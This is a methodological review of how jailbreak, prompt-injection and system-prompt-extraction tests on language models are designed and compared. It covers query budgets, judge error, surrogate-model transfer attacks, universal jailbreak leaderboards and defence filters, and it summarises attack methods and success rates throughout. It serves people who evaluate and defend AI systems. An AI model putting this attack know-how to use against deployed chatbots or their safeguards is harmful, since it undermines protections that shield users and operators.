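Companies often treat the system prompt as confidential, and many tests assume that the attacker can't read it. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with an AI agent that tried to recover the system prompts of 41 commercial models. The agent had ordinary text-only access and 20 attempts per model, and they report that it succeeded on all 41.

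The agent asked for the system prompt in different ways, and Zheng and colleagues counted it as recovered if the answers agreed with each other, with an average similarity of at least 0.7. In one case they could compare the result with text extracted from the software itself, and the similarity was 0.94. For most of the models they had no original to compare with, and a model can give the same invented answer repeatedly. Some of the models, which they reached through a developer interface, may have had no hidden prompt to reveal. About 27% also named the wrong developer, which a real system prompt would be unlikely to do. The figure of 41 out of 41 is therefore probably too high, though the conclusion that system prompts leak easily is well supported.

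They also ran controlled tests on four models whose prompts they knew. An instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the quality of the recovered text by only 6.0%. A longer warning that described known kinds of extraction lowered it by 18.4%.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tests a more serious case, in which the system prompt contains passwords or similar secrets. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems. They put three secrets in a prompt and had an automated attacker send ten messages per round, learning from the replies. Five defences that relied on the model or on screening its input lasted 39 to 277 rounds, or about 390 to 2,770 messages, before a severe leak.

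The query budget therefore partly determines what the attacker can know. After 250 messages, none of these five defences had failed completely. Withholding the system prompt from an attacker who has 5,000 practice queries may only make the attacker use some of those queries to find it.

Deep and colleagues write that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, but combining these defences worked better than that headline finding suggests. With all of them in place and no filter on the output, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and the worst leak scored too low to include any of the three secrets.

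The only single defence that never leaked in 15,000 attacks was a filter in ordinary software that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. However, the scoring program also looked for exact text from the prompt, so the filter blocked almost exactly the replies that the program would have counted as leaks. A reply that conveyed a secret in altered form could have passed the filter and gone uncounted. The result is therefore good evidence that such a filter stops word-for-word leaks, but weak evidence that it stops an attacker from learning what the prompt says.

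A system prompt meets neither condition for a legitimate secret well. Attackers can often extract it with queries, and replacing it doesn't help much because the new version has to give the model more or less the same instructions. A password in the prompt is easy to replace, but only if someone notices the leak, so it shouldn't be there. It is safer to give the attacker the full text of the instructions at the start. A tester who has reason to withhold the text can run the test with and without disclosing it, using the same attack and the same number of queries.

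## Giving reasons for the chosen setting

Testers usually give a reason for their choice of what the attacker may see, send and know. Most published reasons are that the setting is realistic, makes results comparable, produces results that carry over to other settings, or covers the worst case. Any of these can be a good reason for some conclusions but may not support the one the paper draws.

### Realism

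Na and colleagues give their attacker no access to the target because, in real-world applications, "white-box and black-box attacks are impractical". Some systems hide nearly that much. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, call a machine-learning system "invisible" if ordinary users can't readily tell what it did, and describe one that Facebook uses against spam. A spammer may not know whether the system acted, when, or why. But feedback may still arrive late and mixed with the effects of other systems, so even this attacker isn't quite in the hard black-box setting.

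*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compares the attackers assumed in research papers with how 271 industry practitioners use AI, and concludes that research is "often too generous with the attacker". It recommends more work on attacks that succeed without the model's exact outputs. That makes sense for a fraud detector inside a bank, but less so for a chatbot, which has to show people its output to be useful.

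For chatbots, claims that a setting is realistic mostly concern the number of queries. Chen and colleagues allow 25 queries in their most restrictive test, and they cite usage limits and account suspensions. These show that a real attacker can send only a limited number of queries, but not that the limit is 25. At one message a minute, 25 queries take less than half an hour. A better basis for the limit would be the number of refused requests an account can typically make before it is suspended.

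Their main result doesn't depend on the figure being right. Their attack succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-4o with 25 queries, and an attacker with more queries could do at least as well. Xu, Ying and colleagues call it realistic to submit each request once, although a chatbot user can try again after a refusal. Their main result doesn't depend on that claim either, because their success rates were above 95% in several tests, as scored by a lenient judge, and a second try could only have raised them. If the rates had been low, both groups would have needed the realism argument, because a reader could object that a real attacker would have kept going.

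How realistic a setting is also depends on how people access the model. Six of the nine models that Chen and colleagues tested are open-source. Someone who downloads one of these has white-box access, no rate limit and no account that could be banned, so the 25-query budget simulates the limits on a hosted product. A developer who pays for direct access to a hosted model can buy as many queries as the rate limits allow, while a user of a consumer app may face extra filters.

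When a company builds a chatbot on an open-weight model, an attacker has only black-box access to the chatbot but can download the same weights, use gradients to prepare an attack, and then send it to the chatbot. If testers know that a product uses an open model and still forbid using the downloaded model as a surrogate, their setting is harder than the one real attackers face.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tests a weaker attacker than the one it calls realistic. The realistic attacker can read the replies and "iterate across multiple queries". In the experiment, the researchers ran 250 prewritten prompts once each on seven open-weight models hosted on their own machine, and nobody revised a prompt after reading a reply. The judge counted 29.1% of the responses as at least partly harmful. This figure applies to an attacker with a fixed list of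 prompts, and it doesn't show how well a commercial product's filters would work.

### Comparability

An adaptive attacker sends different messages to each model, so a difference in success rates may come from the attacker's search for a prompt that works as much as from the models. Maple and colleagues avoid this in the MLCommons benchmark by sending each prompt in a separate conversation, with no "conversational history, adaptive attack iteration, or human intervention".

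Each model first receives the 264 harmful requests in plain form. It then receives the same requests rewritten with known jailbreaks, of which 11 count towards the results. The headline measure, the Resilience Gap, is the fall in the share of safe responses:

$$RG = NVR_{\text{baseline}} - NVR_{\text{attack}}$$

NVR stands for the non-violating response rate. A model that responds safely to 90% of the plain requests and 75% of the rewritten ones has a gap of 15 percentage points. The subtraction matters because some models answer harmful requests without any jailbreak, and the attack success rate alone would include those answers even though the attack didn't cause them.

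For most categories of harm, a response counts as a violation if it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable or gives usable help with it. A response that condemns a crime but then explains how to commit it is still a violation.

Maple and colleagues chose the models by their recent downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with at most one per vendor in each of two size classes. They left out closed models for now, because open-weight models let them control who keeps the test prompts, and because providers' terms may forbid adversarial testing. Open weights also make the tests easier to repeat. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that companies update closed models silently, so later researchers can't confirm they are testing the same system. The drawback of using only open-weight models is that the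 benchmark leaves out the models behind the most widely used chatbots. Even with open weights, the benchmark lost two of its ten chosen models when the company hosting them changed its offering.

The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses by 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average increase of about 21 points. If every model counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Three of them gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these three recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or answered in a form that the judge couldn't read.

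The rate of unsafe responses depended on both the kind of jailbreak and the kind of request. Role-play and templates drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and structured formats 32.8%. Attacks that encoded or slightly altered the text, or directly told the model to drop its rules, did so only 12% to 15% of the time. For requests about violent crime, the unsafe rate rose from 1.56%, the lowest of any category, to 16.67%. The lower figure represents only three of 192 responses.

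The absolute rates are hard to trust because of the judge. On a set of 859 responses that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it made errors at the same rates in the benchmark, and p is the true share of unsafe responses, the measured share would be

$$m = (1-0.164)\,p + 0.379\,(1-p) = 0.379 + 0.457\,p$$

The judge must have wrongly marked safe responses as unsafe far less often in the benchmark than on the labelled set, perhaps because more of the benchmark's responses were plain refusals. At the labelled set's false-positive rate, it would have marked at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe even if all were safe, but the measured share under attack was 18.65%, and even the most successful category of jailbreak stayed below 37.9%. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the published results. Maple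 and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise and rely more on grades relative to a reference model, which cancel only the errors that all models share.

The comparison also holds only within one version of the benchmark. An earlier version reported a gap of 19.8 points, but it used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the fall to 7.57 isn't evidence that models have become safer.

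### What one prompt can show about a persistent attacker

Suppose an attacker tries all 11 jailbreaks on each request until one works. Maple and colleagues publish averages over responses, which don't reveal how many requests at least one jailbreak would break. The share must be at least 35.7%, because some role-play or template attack did at least that well on its own, and it could be close to 100%. If every jailbreak had an independent 18.65% chance, the share would be

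$$1-(1-0.1865)^{11} \approx 90\%$$

All these figures use the judge's verdicts, and its false alarms add up over 11 tries too. MLCommons keeps the individual responses, so it could calculate the real share for this attacker. It could not use those records to work out how well an attacker would do by reading the replies and changing approach.

Models may rank differently when attackers can retry than when they get only one attempt per request. Suppose each attempt on model A has an independent 5% chance of success, while attacks on model B always succeed for 10% of requests and never for the rest. With one attempt per request, the attacker succeeds on 5% of requests on A and 10% on B, so A looks twice as robust. With 50 attempts per request, the attacker succeeds on 92% of requests on A and still only 10% on B.

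### Generality

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tests 19 attacks and 15 defences in a setting where the attacker can't hold a conversation with the model. It calls this setting "the most actionable regime for practical defense recommendations" because attacks that work there remain usable in looser settings. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a defence can stop every attack in the restrictive setting and still fail against one that only a looser setting permits.

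A filter that examines each message on its own might stop every harmful request that fits in one message and still miss a request that the user spreads over six harmless-looking messages. Advice based on tests with single messages could lead a company whose customers hold long conversations to choose this filter.

CASCADE's own setting is also less restrictive than "single-turn" suggests. The attacker has a budget of 5 to 80 tries per request, depending on the type of attack, and needs only one success. As a baseline, the researchers sent 100 harmful requests without a jailbreak and repeated each one as often as each budget allowed. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

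| Tries per request | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 46% | 7% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 56% | 7% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 63% | 8% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 67% | 11% | 9% |

On Vicuna, an older open model, repeated tries alone broke the model on nearly every request. They made little difference on the two strongest models, where some of the small rise in success may come from judge errors over 80 replies. A defence for Vicuna could therefore pass a test with five tries but fail against a patient user with no attack technique.

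CASCADE tests the defences with five attacks that did well against undefended models, which limits the advice further. Zhou and Wang found that the strongest attack before a defence is switched on may not be the strongest afterwards. CASCADE's finding that certain combinations of defences work well is useful for anyone facing these known attacks, but it isn't evidence about attacks designed to beat those combinations.

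Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, use a restrictive setting and draw the right conclusion from it. Their test for FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, combines 67 known jailbreak techniques and excludes attacks that adapt to the target's replies. They call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

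| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 combinations guided by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues treat a failure in this test as proof of weak safeguards, but write that passing it "does not guarantee a secure model". A model could pass and still be vulnerable because the test tries only 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations of techniques. If those 1,000 were a simple random sample and none worked, the true share of working combinations could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be about 300,000 working jailbreaks, not counting the adaptive attacks that the test leaves out.

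### The worst case

Nasr and colleagues ask whether a defence can be broken at all, however much effort it takes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports successful attacks on seven defences for image classifiers, likewise treats a defence that takes ten seconds to break as no more robust than one that takes one second. The paper also argues that a threat model should at least let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training algorithm.

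A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence is unbreakable, especially for language models. Against image classifiers, gradient methods reliably found inputs close to the worst possible. Rando and colleagues explain why this is harder for language models: text can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, and "harmful output" has no formula to maximise. In early 2025 they judged that people still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. A "worst-case" test of a language model therefore uses the best attack the testers could find, and the true worst case may be much worse.

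### The reply from cost

Apruzzese and colleagues object to worst-case tests for a different reason. They argue that "actual attackers use simple tactics", that any attacker with enough resources will succeed, and that the purpose of security is to make success expensive. They cite the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that optimising a deceptive input is the cheap part of an attack, and that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common. On this view, a defence that raises the price of an attack from $1 to $1,000 is worth having even though someone can break it.

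Their evidence comes from 2022 and earlier, and mostly concerns spam, phishing and malware. They also accept that more capable attackers could appear later. Still, the argument applies to anyone deciding what to spend on defences. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, conclude that many threats don't justify the cost of a robust model, because an attack is unlikely or a simpler safeguard works better. For example, a bank could require a person to approve every transfer instead of trying to make its assistant impossible to fool. Raff and colleagues see "lab" threat models as useful for a separate purpose, helping researchers learn what models can withstand.

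Researchers can also take the argument about attackers' limited resources too far. Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, use the threat model based on those limits to test commercial and open-source chatbot filters. They leave out text strings found with gradients, because finding them takes expertise and computing power. But once someone publishes such a string, anyone can paste it into a chat, so the threat model should consider the resources the next attacker needs, which may be almost none. In CASCADE's tests, prepared text from one gradient attack succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 56% for plain requests repeated the same number of times. On GPT-4o, the figures were 15% and 7%.

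The same applies to the prices that Timm and colleagues report. They estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If an attacker uses the $58 jailbreak for 1,000 requests, the search costs about six cents per request, and someone who copies the jailbreak pays nothing for the search.

### Measuring cost

The ordinary attack success rate doesn't measure effort. As *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out, a success on the first query counts the same as one that uses the whole budget. The paper instead gives each success less credit the more steps it took. The resulting score favours efficient attacks, but it doesn't show how much effort an attack takes.

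*TRACE* (2026) has a more direct measure, the expected cost per success:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\bar{b}}{ASR}$$

Here b̄ is the average effort spent per request, including requests where the attack failed. Suppose an attack uses 20 queries per request on average and succeeds on 40% of requests. Each success then takes 50 queries. If a defence raises the average to 45 queries and lowers the success rate to 10%, each success takes 450 queries. At two cents a query, the cost per success rises from $1 to $9. That could make the attack too expensive for a spammer who needs thousands of successes, but it won't stop someone who needs only one.

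Averages also don't show which requests are easy targets. An attacker who can choose what to ask for will pick requests where attacks succeed quickly, and so will need less effort than average.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure effort as the number of arithmetic operations an attack needs. This allows white-box and black-box attacks to be compared, but it leaves out labour and the risk of losing an account. The researchers gave each attack up to ten steps and recorded how much computation it took to succeed on half of the requests. On the fully trained version of Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, prewritten templates needed about 26 trillion operations per request and a gradient attack about 504 trillion. After ten steps, the templates had succeeded on 90% of requests and the gradient attack on 54%.

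The simple method used less compute and succeeded more often, which supports the case for testing attacks that need little compute. But ten steps is very few for this gradient attack, which Lin and colleagues ran with a limit of 500. Both attacks also took very little compute. A processor that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would take about a quarter of a second for the templates and five seconds for the gradient attack. A twentyfold difference at this scale wouldn't deter anyone. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* makes the same point about differences of seconds.

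The choice of attack can also distort a comparison between models. The gradient attack took 20 times as many resources on the largest Qwen 2.5 model in the study as on the smallest, while the templates took only 2.8 times as many. A tester who measured only the gradient attack would greatly overstate how much safer the larger model is, because a real attacker would use the templates.

### Matching the setting to the question

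Finding out whether a defence can be broken and measuring how much effort that takes require different tests. The table covers these and two other common purposes. No black-box test can strictly certify a defence, because somebody may later find an attack that nobody tried, so the table gives the closest substitute for that purpose.

| Purpose | Setting to use | What the result can support | What stays open |
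|---|---|---|---|
| Show that a model has a weakness | The hardest setting in which the attack still works | A confirmed success, which also counts in every easier setting with the same target | Whether the model is safe, if the attack fails |
| Certify a defence | The easiest setting a serious attacker might have: full knowledge of the defence, many queries, conversations if the product allows them, and white-box access if possible | A success refutes the defence; a failure shows only that it withstood these attacks at this level of effort | Attacks that nobody tried |
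| Rank models | The same requests, judge, sampling settings and number of attempts for every model, with results at several budgets | An order for that setting and those attacks | The order for attackers with more queries, or with attacks tailored to each model |
| Estimate risk in use | The deployed product with its filters and account bans, and the access and budget of one specified attacker, including published attacks they could copy | A success rate and a cost per success for that attacker | How many such attackers exist and how much harm each success does |

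## Checking comparisons and reporting the result

Readers will compare a published success rate with others, which may come from tests that differ in more than the attacker's access. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) treat each result as a joint measurement of a model, an attack, a defence, a sample of requests and a judge. They consider two results directly comparable only if all five match, including their settings. A reader can therefore attribute a gap between two results to the attacker's access only if nothing else changed between the runs.

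Chance is the quickest explanation to check. Suppose two teams test 100 requests each and report 30% and 20%. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{100}+\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{100}}\approx 6.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 10-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it. A gap between 60% and 20% would be more than six standard errors.

### Auditing the Q-FAKER comparison

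The main experiment by Na and colleagues is useful to audit because the attack with the least access, Q-FAKER, scores the highest. They attacked BERT classifiers with 1,000 texts from each of eight datasets. The other attacks could query the target up to ten times per text, while Q-FAKER made one attempt and sent no queries. The table gives success rates for four of the datasets.

| Attack | Assassin (spam) | Enron (spam) | EDENCE (sensitive information) | FAS (sensitive information) |
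|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepwordBug | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| PWWS | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TextFooler | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SememePSO | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| BERT-Attack | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| CT-GAT | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.1% | 10.0% |
| Q-FAKER | 5.1% | 0.7% | 54.6% | 43.3% |
| Average text length | 309 words | 312 words | 22 words | 29 words |

An attacker limited to ten queries would do better with Q-FAKER than with these rivals. But the results don't show how well the rivals work with the number of queries they were designed to use.

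Most of the rival attacks replace words, and must first work out which words matter. Na and colleagues estimate that the work for this step usually grows in proportion to the length of the text. If it takes one query per word, an attack on an average Enron email needs about 312 queries before it changes anything, and an average EDENCE text needs 22. A limit of ten queries would stop such an attack before it changed a word, however weak the target. Na and colleagues also tried limits between 1 and 20 queries, but 20 is too few for an average text in any of these four datasets.

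Another experiment by Na and colleagues suggests how much the cap mattered. They let the rival attacks query a separate source model until they succeeded, then tried the resulting texts on a target that no attack had queried. BERT-Attack succeeded on 33.8% of FAS texts, compared with 2.5% in the main experiment, but the cap may not explain the whole difference because the targets were different kinds of neural network. Q-FAKER still did best on three of the four datasets, by 2 to 31 percentage points, and tied with BERT-Attack at 49.4% on the fourth, a toxicity dataset called HSOL. This experiment is better evidence for Q-FAKER than the main one because none of the attacks had access to the target.

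The comparison with CT-GAT is also more informative than the others. CT-GAT doesn't use the target's output, so its ten queries amount to ten attempts. Q-FAKER had only one attempt and still did far better on the sensitive-information datasets. CT-GAT scored about 2.7 points higher on HSOL, but its training data included that dataset.

Na and colleagues include failed runs in some of their average query counts but not in others. They list an average of 9.99 queries for CT-GAT on Enron, where it had two successes in 1,000. Two whole numbers can't average 9.99, so that figure must include failed runs. SememePSO's average of 5.00 on Assassin comes from a single success, so it must exclude failed runs. If each of CT-GAT's failed runs used all ten queries, its successful runs on FAS averaged about three queries, far fewer than the listed 9.32.

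The attacks also changed the texts by different amounts. Q-FAKER keeps the first half of a text and writes a new ending. On Jigsaw, another toxicity dataset, its successful texts had an average similarity of 0.57 to the originals, compared with 0.83 for BERT-Attack. When Na and colleagues let Q-FAKER rewrite more than half of a text, it succeeded more often, but the similarity fell sharply.

A rewritten text may deserve a different label. In one published example, a sentence saying that two people were in Enron's office of the chairman was changed to say that they were in the same Enron group. If the new sentence is no longer sensitive, the classifier's changed answer is correct, but the attack still counts as a success. On FAS, human readers gave the correct label to 84% of original texts and 82% of altered ones, so this problem was probably small there. Na and colleagues report no such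 check for EDENCE, where Q-FAKER had its highest score.

Q-FAKER's scores vary from 0.7% to 54.6% even though the attacker's access to the target doesn't change. One possible reason is the surrogate's training data. Na and colleagues trained the surrogate on about 2,000 Assassin emails to attack the Enron classifier, but on about 16,000 Enron emails to attack the Assassin classifier. Text length may also matter, but they didn't test either explanation.

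To measure how much additional queries help, a tester could run the same competing attacks with limits of 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, and require the same minimum similarity from every attack.

### Giving rival attacks the same access

An unfair comparison can also favour the attack with more access. Suya and colleagues examined a paper on image classifiers that compared a new attack, ODS-RGF, with an existing one, Square Attack. ODS-RGF used four surrogate models to guide its queries, while Square Attack used none. ODS-RGF looked like a large improvement because it needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack.

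Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first prepared a transfer attack on the surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the pictures where the transfer attack failed.

| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attack | Four | 100% | 117 |

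With equal access, the older method needed less than a tenth as many queries as the new one. The earlier advantage had come from the surrogates, which ODS-RGF had used poorly.

The average of 117 queries probably combines two different groups of pictures. If a successful transfer takes one query and the rest of the pictures take the usual 2,317 each, about 95% of the pictures must have transferred. An attacker limited to ten queries could then succeed on most pictures, even though the average is much higher than ten.

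This was a single re-run, so it doesn't show how many other published improvements would disappear under the same check. But the check is simple enough for reviewers to request whenever a new attack has help that the baselines lack.

### Comparing attacks by running time

Transfer attacks do most of their computation on surrogate models, so the number of queries to the target is a poor measure of their effort. Researchers often give each attack the same number of steps on the surrogate instead. Suya and colleagues object that a step takes much longer in some attacks than in others, and that a real attacker cares about the time available.

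They ran transfer attacks for 30 minutes per batch of pictures. With the same number of steps, the MIDI-FGSM attack did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast, so it completed about twice as many steps in the same time and did better. MIDI-FGSM also reached a success rate of nearly 80% in less time than a slower attack, Admix-FGSM, took to run its usual 40 steps.

Running an attack for longer doesn't always make it more successful. Against one classifier trained to resist attacks, the success rate peaked after about ten steps. An attacker with no access to the target would have trouble finding that peak, because the attack fooled the surrogates almost immediately and its score on them kept improving afterwards. Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until success on the target levels off, which a tester can observe even when the simulated attacker can't.

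Running time depends on the hardware. For attacks that query a hosted chatbot, the provider's response time and rate limits may affect it more than the attacker's computer does. It is best to report the hardware, running time and number of queries together.

Suya and colleagues also warn that an easy test can hide differences between attacks. Nearly every attack they tried had a success rate close to 100% against ordinary classifiers when allowed to change the picture enough. When they halved the permitted change, some fell below 60%. Against a classifier trained to resist attacks, the best and worst were about 30 percentage points apart. A hard test can hide differences too, as the attacks compared with Q-FAKER scored too close to zero to rank. In either case, the tester needs a different budget before ranking the attacks.

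### Changing the environment

Attack success rates against one model can vary greatly with the task. According to VentureBeat, which cites Anthropic's system card, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate within 200 attempts in a coding environment. In a graphical environment, where the model operates a computer through its screen, the rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200. These figures are for the model without added safeguards. Safeguards lowered the graphical rate within 200 attempts to 57.1%.

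The scenarios probably changed along with the system, although VentureBeat describes this as the same attack on a different system. For the later Opus 5, Anthropic used 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The graphical-interface results for Opus 4.6 also fit 14 scenarios, with the attacker succeeding in 11 without safeguards and 8 with them. The 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 14 is about 49% to 95%, so chance can't explain the difference from zero. The difference of three scenarios is much weaker evidence about the safeguards.

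Evidence on a related problem, users making harmful requests, also suggests that graphical environments are harder to secure. In the system card, Anthropic largely agrees with an assessment that safeguards were weaker in graphical computer use than in conversation. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that its usual alignment training is "likely less effective in GUI settings". However, a model could resist harmful requests well and still obey instructions hidden on a screen.

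Coding was the easier environment to attack in the tests of Opus 5, but the attacker in those tests had already practised on the coding scenarios. The 0% for Opus 4.6 may therefore partly reflect a less prepared attacker, and it doesn't show that coding environments are safe in general.

Safeguards can change the attack success rate even when the model and the scenarios stay the same. Without added safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software, presumably with its safeguards on.

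Similar success rates can be misleading too. VentureBeat also reports a 78.5% jailbreak success rate for GPT-5.2 in conversations of several turns, from a test by the security company Promptfoo. This is almost identical to the 78.6% for Opus 4.6, but the GPT-5.2 test used jailbreaks in conversation and the Opus 4.6 test used prompt injections on a computer screen, so we can't tell from the two figures which model is safer.

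### Comparing open and closed models

Hong and colleagues ran 16 black-box attacks on 11 models, using 100 harmful requests and no added defence. They grouped the models by how they accessed them in the experiment. Six models ran through a provider's interface, and five smaller ones ran locally, where the researchers could also see the internals. The attacks' average success rate was 26.5% on the hosted models and 36.8% on the local ones.

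Before the attacks, the local models had already answered 36.0% of the plain requests harmfully, compared with 10.3% for the hosted models. Hong and colleagues therefore counted separately the requests that became harmful under attack and those that stopped being harmful. The success rate under attack is

$$\text{attacked} = \text{plain} + \text{newly harmful} - \text{no longer harmful}$$

$$\text{Hosted: } 10.3 + 20.4 - 4.2 = 26.5$$

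$$\text{Local: } 36.0 + 21.2 - 20.3 \approx 36.8$$

The attacks produced new harmful answers at almost the same rate in both groups. The estimated difference was 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 points in one direction to 1.3 in the other.

The 20.3% in the local group means that attacks often made a model safer. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but only 24.8% under attack. Hong and colleagues found one possible reason, which is that a model can sometimes answer a direct request but not understand the disguised version. A real attacker would ask directly. If an attacker tries both the plain request and one attack, the success rate is the sum of the plain and newly harmful shares, which is 30.7% for the hosted models and 57.2% for the local ones. The gap between the two groups then grows from about 10 points to more than 26.

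The amount of new harm in the two groups is nearly equal, but this also depends on the denominator. The local models had refused fewer plain requests, so the attacks had fewer refusals to overturn. As a share of the requests that models handled safely at first, new harm was about 21.2/64.0, or 33%, in the local group and 20.4/89.7, or 23%, in the hosted group. This comparison is also imperfect, because the remaining requests may not be equally difficult for the two groups.

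The group labels also affect the comparison. DeepSeek-V3 has open weights, but Hong and colleagues reached it through an interface and put it in the hosted group. Moving it to the open group changes the average rates of new harm to 17.1% for closed models and 23.8% for open ones, so the near-tie isn't a finding about open and closed models. The models also differ in size and safety training, and Hong and colleagues don't attribute the differences in harm rates to access alone.

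### Helper models and judges

The attacker's helper model can change the result even when the attack and target stay the same. Hong and colleagues ran an attack called ABJAttack on Qwen3-8B, using four different helper models to write part of the prompt. They scored the saved replies in three ways. A judge based on GPT-4.1 mini received only the reply. The HarmBench judge received the reply and a description of the harmful behaviour, which was the full attack prompt in one run and the original request in another.

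| Helper model | Judge sees only the reply | HarmBench judge with the attack prompt | HarmBench judge with the original request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 61.0% | 89.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3% | 92.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.0% | 83.0% | 3.0% |

Changing the helper moved the success rate by up to 34 points under the first judge, partly because GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 sometimes refused to help. Changing what the HarmBench judge received moved the rate by 71 to 87 points, although the replies were identical. Hong and colleagues had no human labels for these replies, so we can't tell which column is most accurate.

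The choice of judge can change whether a defence appears to work. One defence raised the attack success rate by 3.2 points under the judge that saw only the reply, but lowered it by 2.0 points under a simple check for refusal phrases.

Researchers can estimate this kind of error using human labels. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, labelled 2,000 replies by hand and compared several judges with those labels. The last column below shows the share of replies each judge would label harmful if exactly half were harmful.

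| Judge | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged | Reported rate if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-7B | 52% | 8% | 28% |
| HarmBench judge | 18% | 4% | 43% |
| Llama3-70B with the researchers' own instructions | 6% | 10% | 52% |

The last two judges had almost the same overall accuracy, 92% and 91%, but they would differ by nine points on these replies. When two papers use different judges, it is best to score both sets of saved replies with one judge and have people check a sample from each set.

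### Attempts at common ground

Researchers who attack image classifiers have shared standards that make comparisons easier. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that an image attack succeeds when the classifier gives the wrong label, and that researchers usually limit how far the pixels may change. Language-model researchers have not agreed on what counts as success or how much an attack may change the input. Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing one kind of harm at a time, because a combined score can mix safety failures with deliberate design choices, such as some developers' decision not to train their models to refuse to reproduce copyrighted text.

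They also note that an attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, so a failure means the test is faulty. Language-model testers have largely lost this check. Automated attacks on language models could fail even without such limits, so testers couldn't tell from a low success rate whether the model was robust or the attack was poor.

Boreiko and colleagues propose a shared limit on the input to compare attacks that produce natural sentences with attacks that produce strings of nonsense. They measured how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a large collection of ordinary text, and they reject inputs with too many rare pairs. Under this limit, 99.9% of ordinary text passes. They adapted five attacks to the limit and tested them on ten models with 300 harmful requests.

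| Attack | No limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PRS (from Andriushchenko and colleagues) | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The limit blocked almost all inputs from the original versions of PRS and GCG. Testing only those versions would have made PAIR look better than PRS, even though the adapted PRS was about six times as successful as PAIR. Suya and colleagues found the same problem with Square Attack. For a comparison to be fair, testers should first try to adapt each attack to the rules.

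The limit doesn't suit every product. It rejected 68.7% of the test requests in Finnish and 29.0% in German, but none in Chinese or Korean. The limit also doesn't standardise black-box access. The attacker may use the model's weights, although only GCG needed them.

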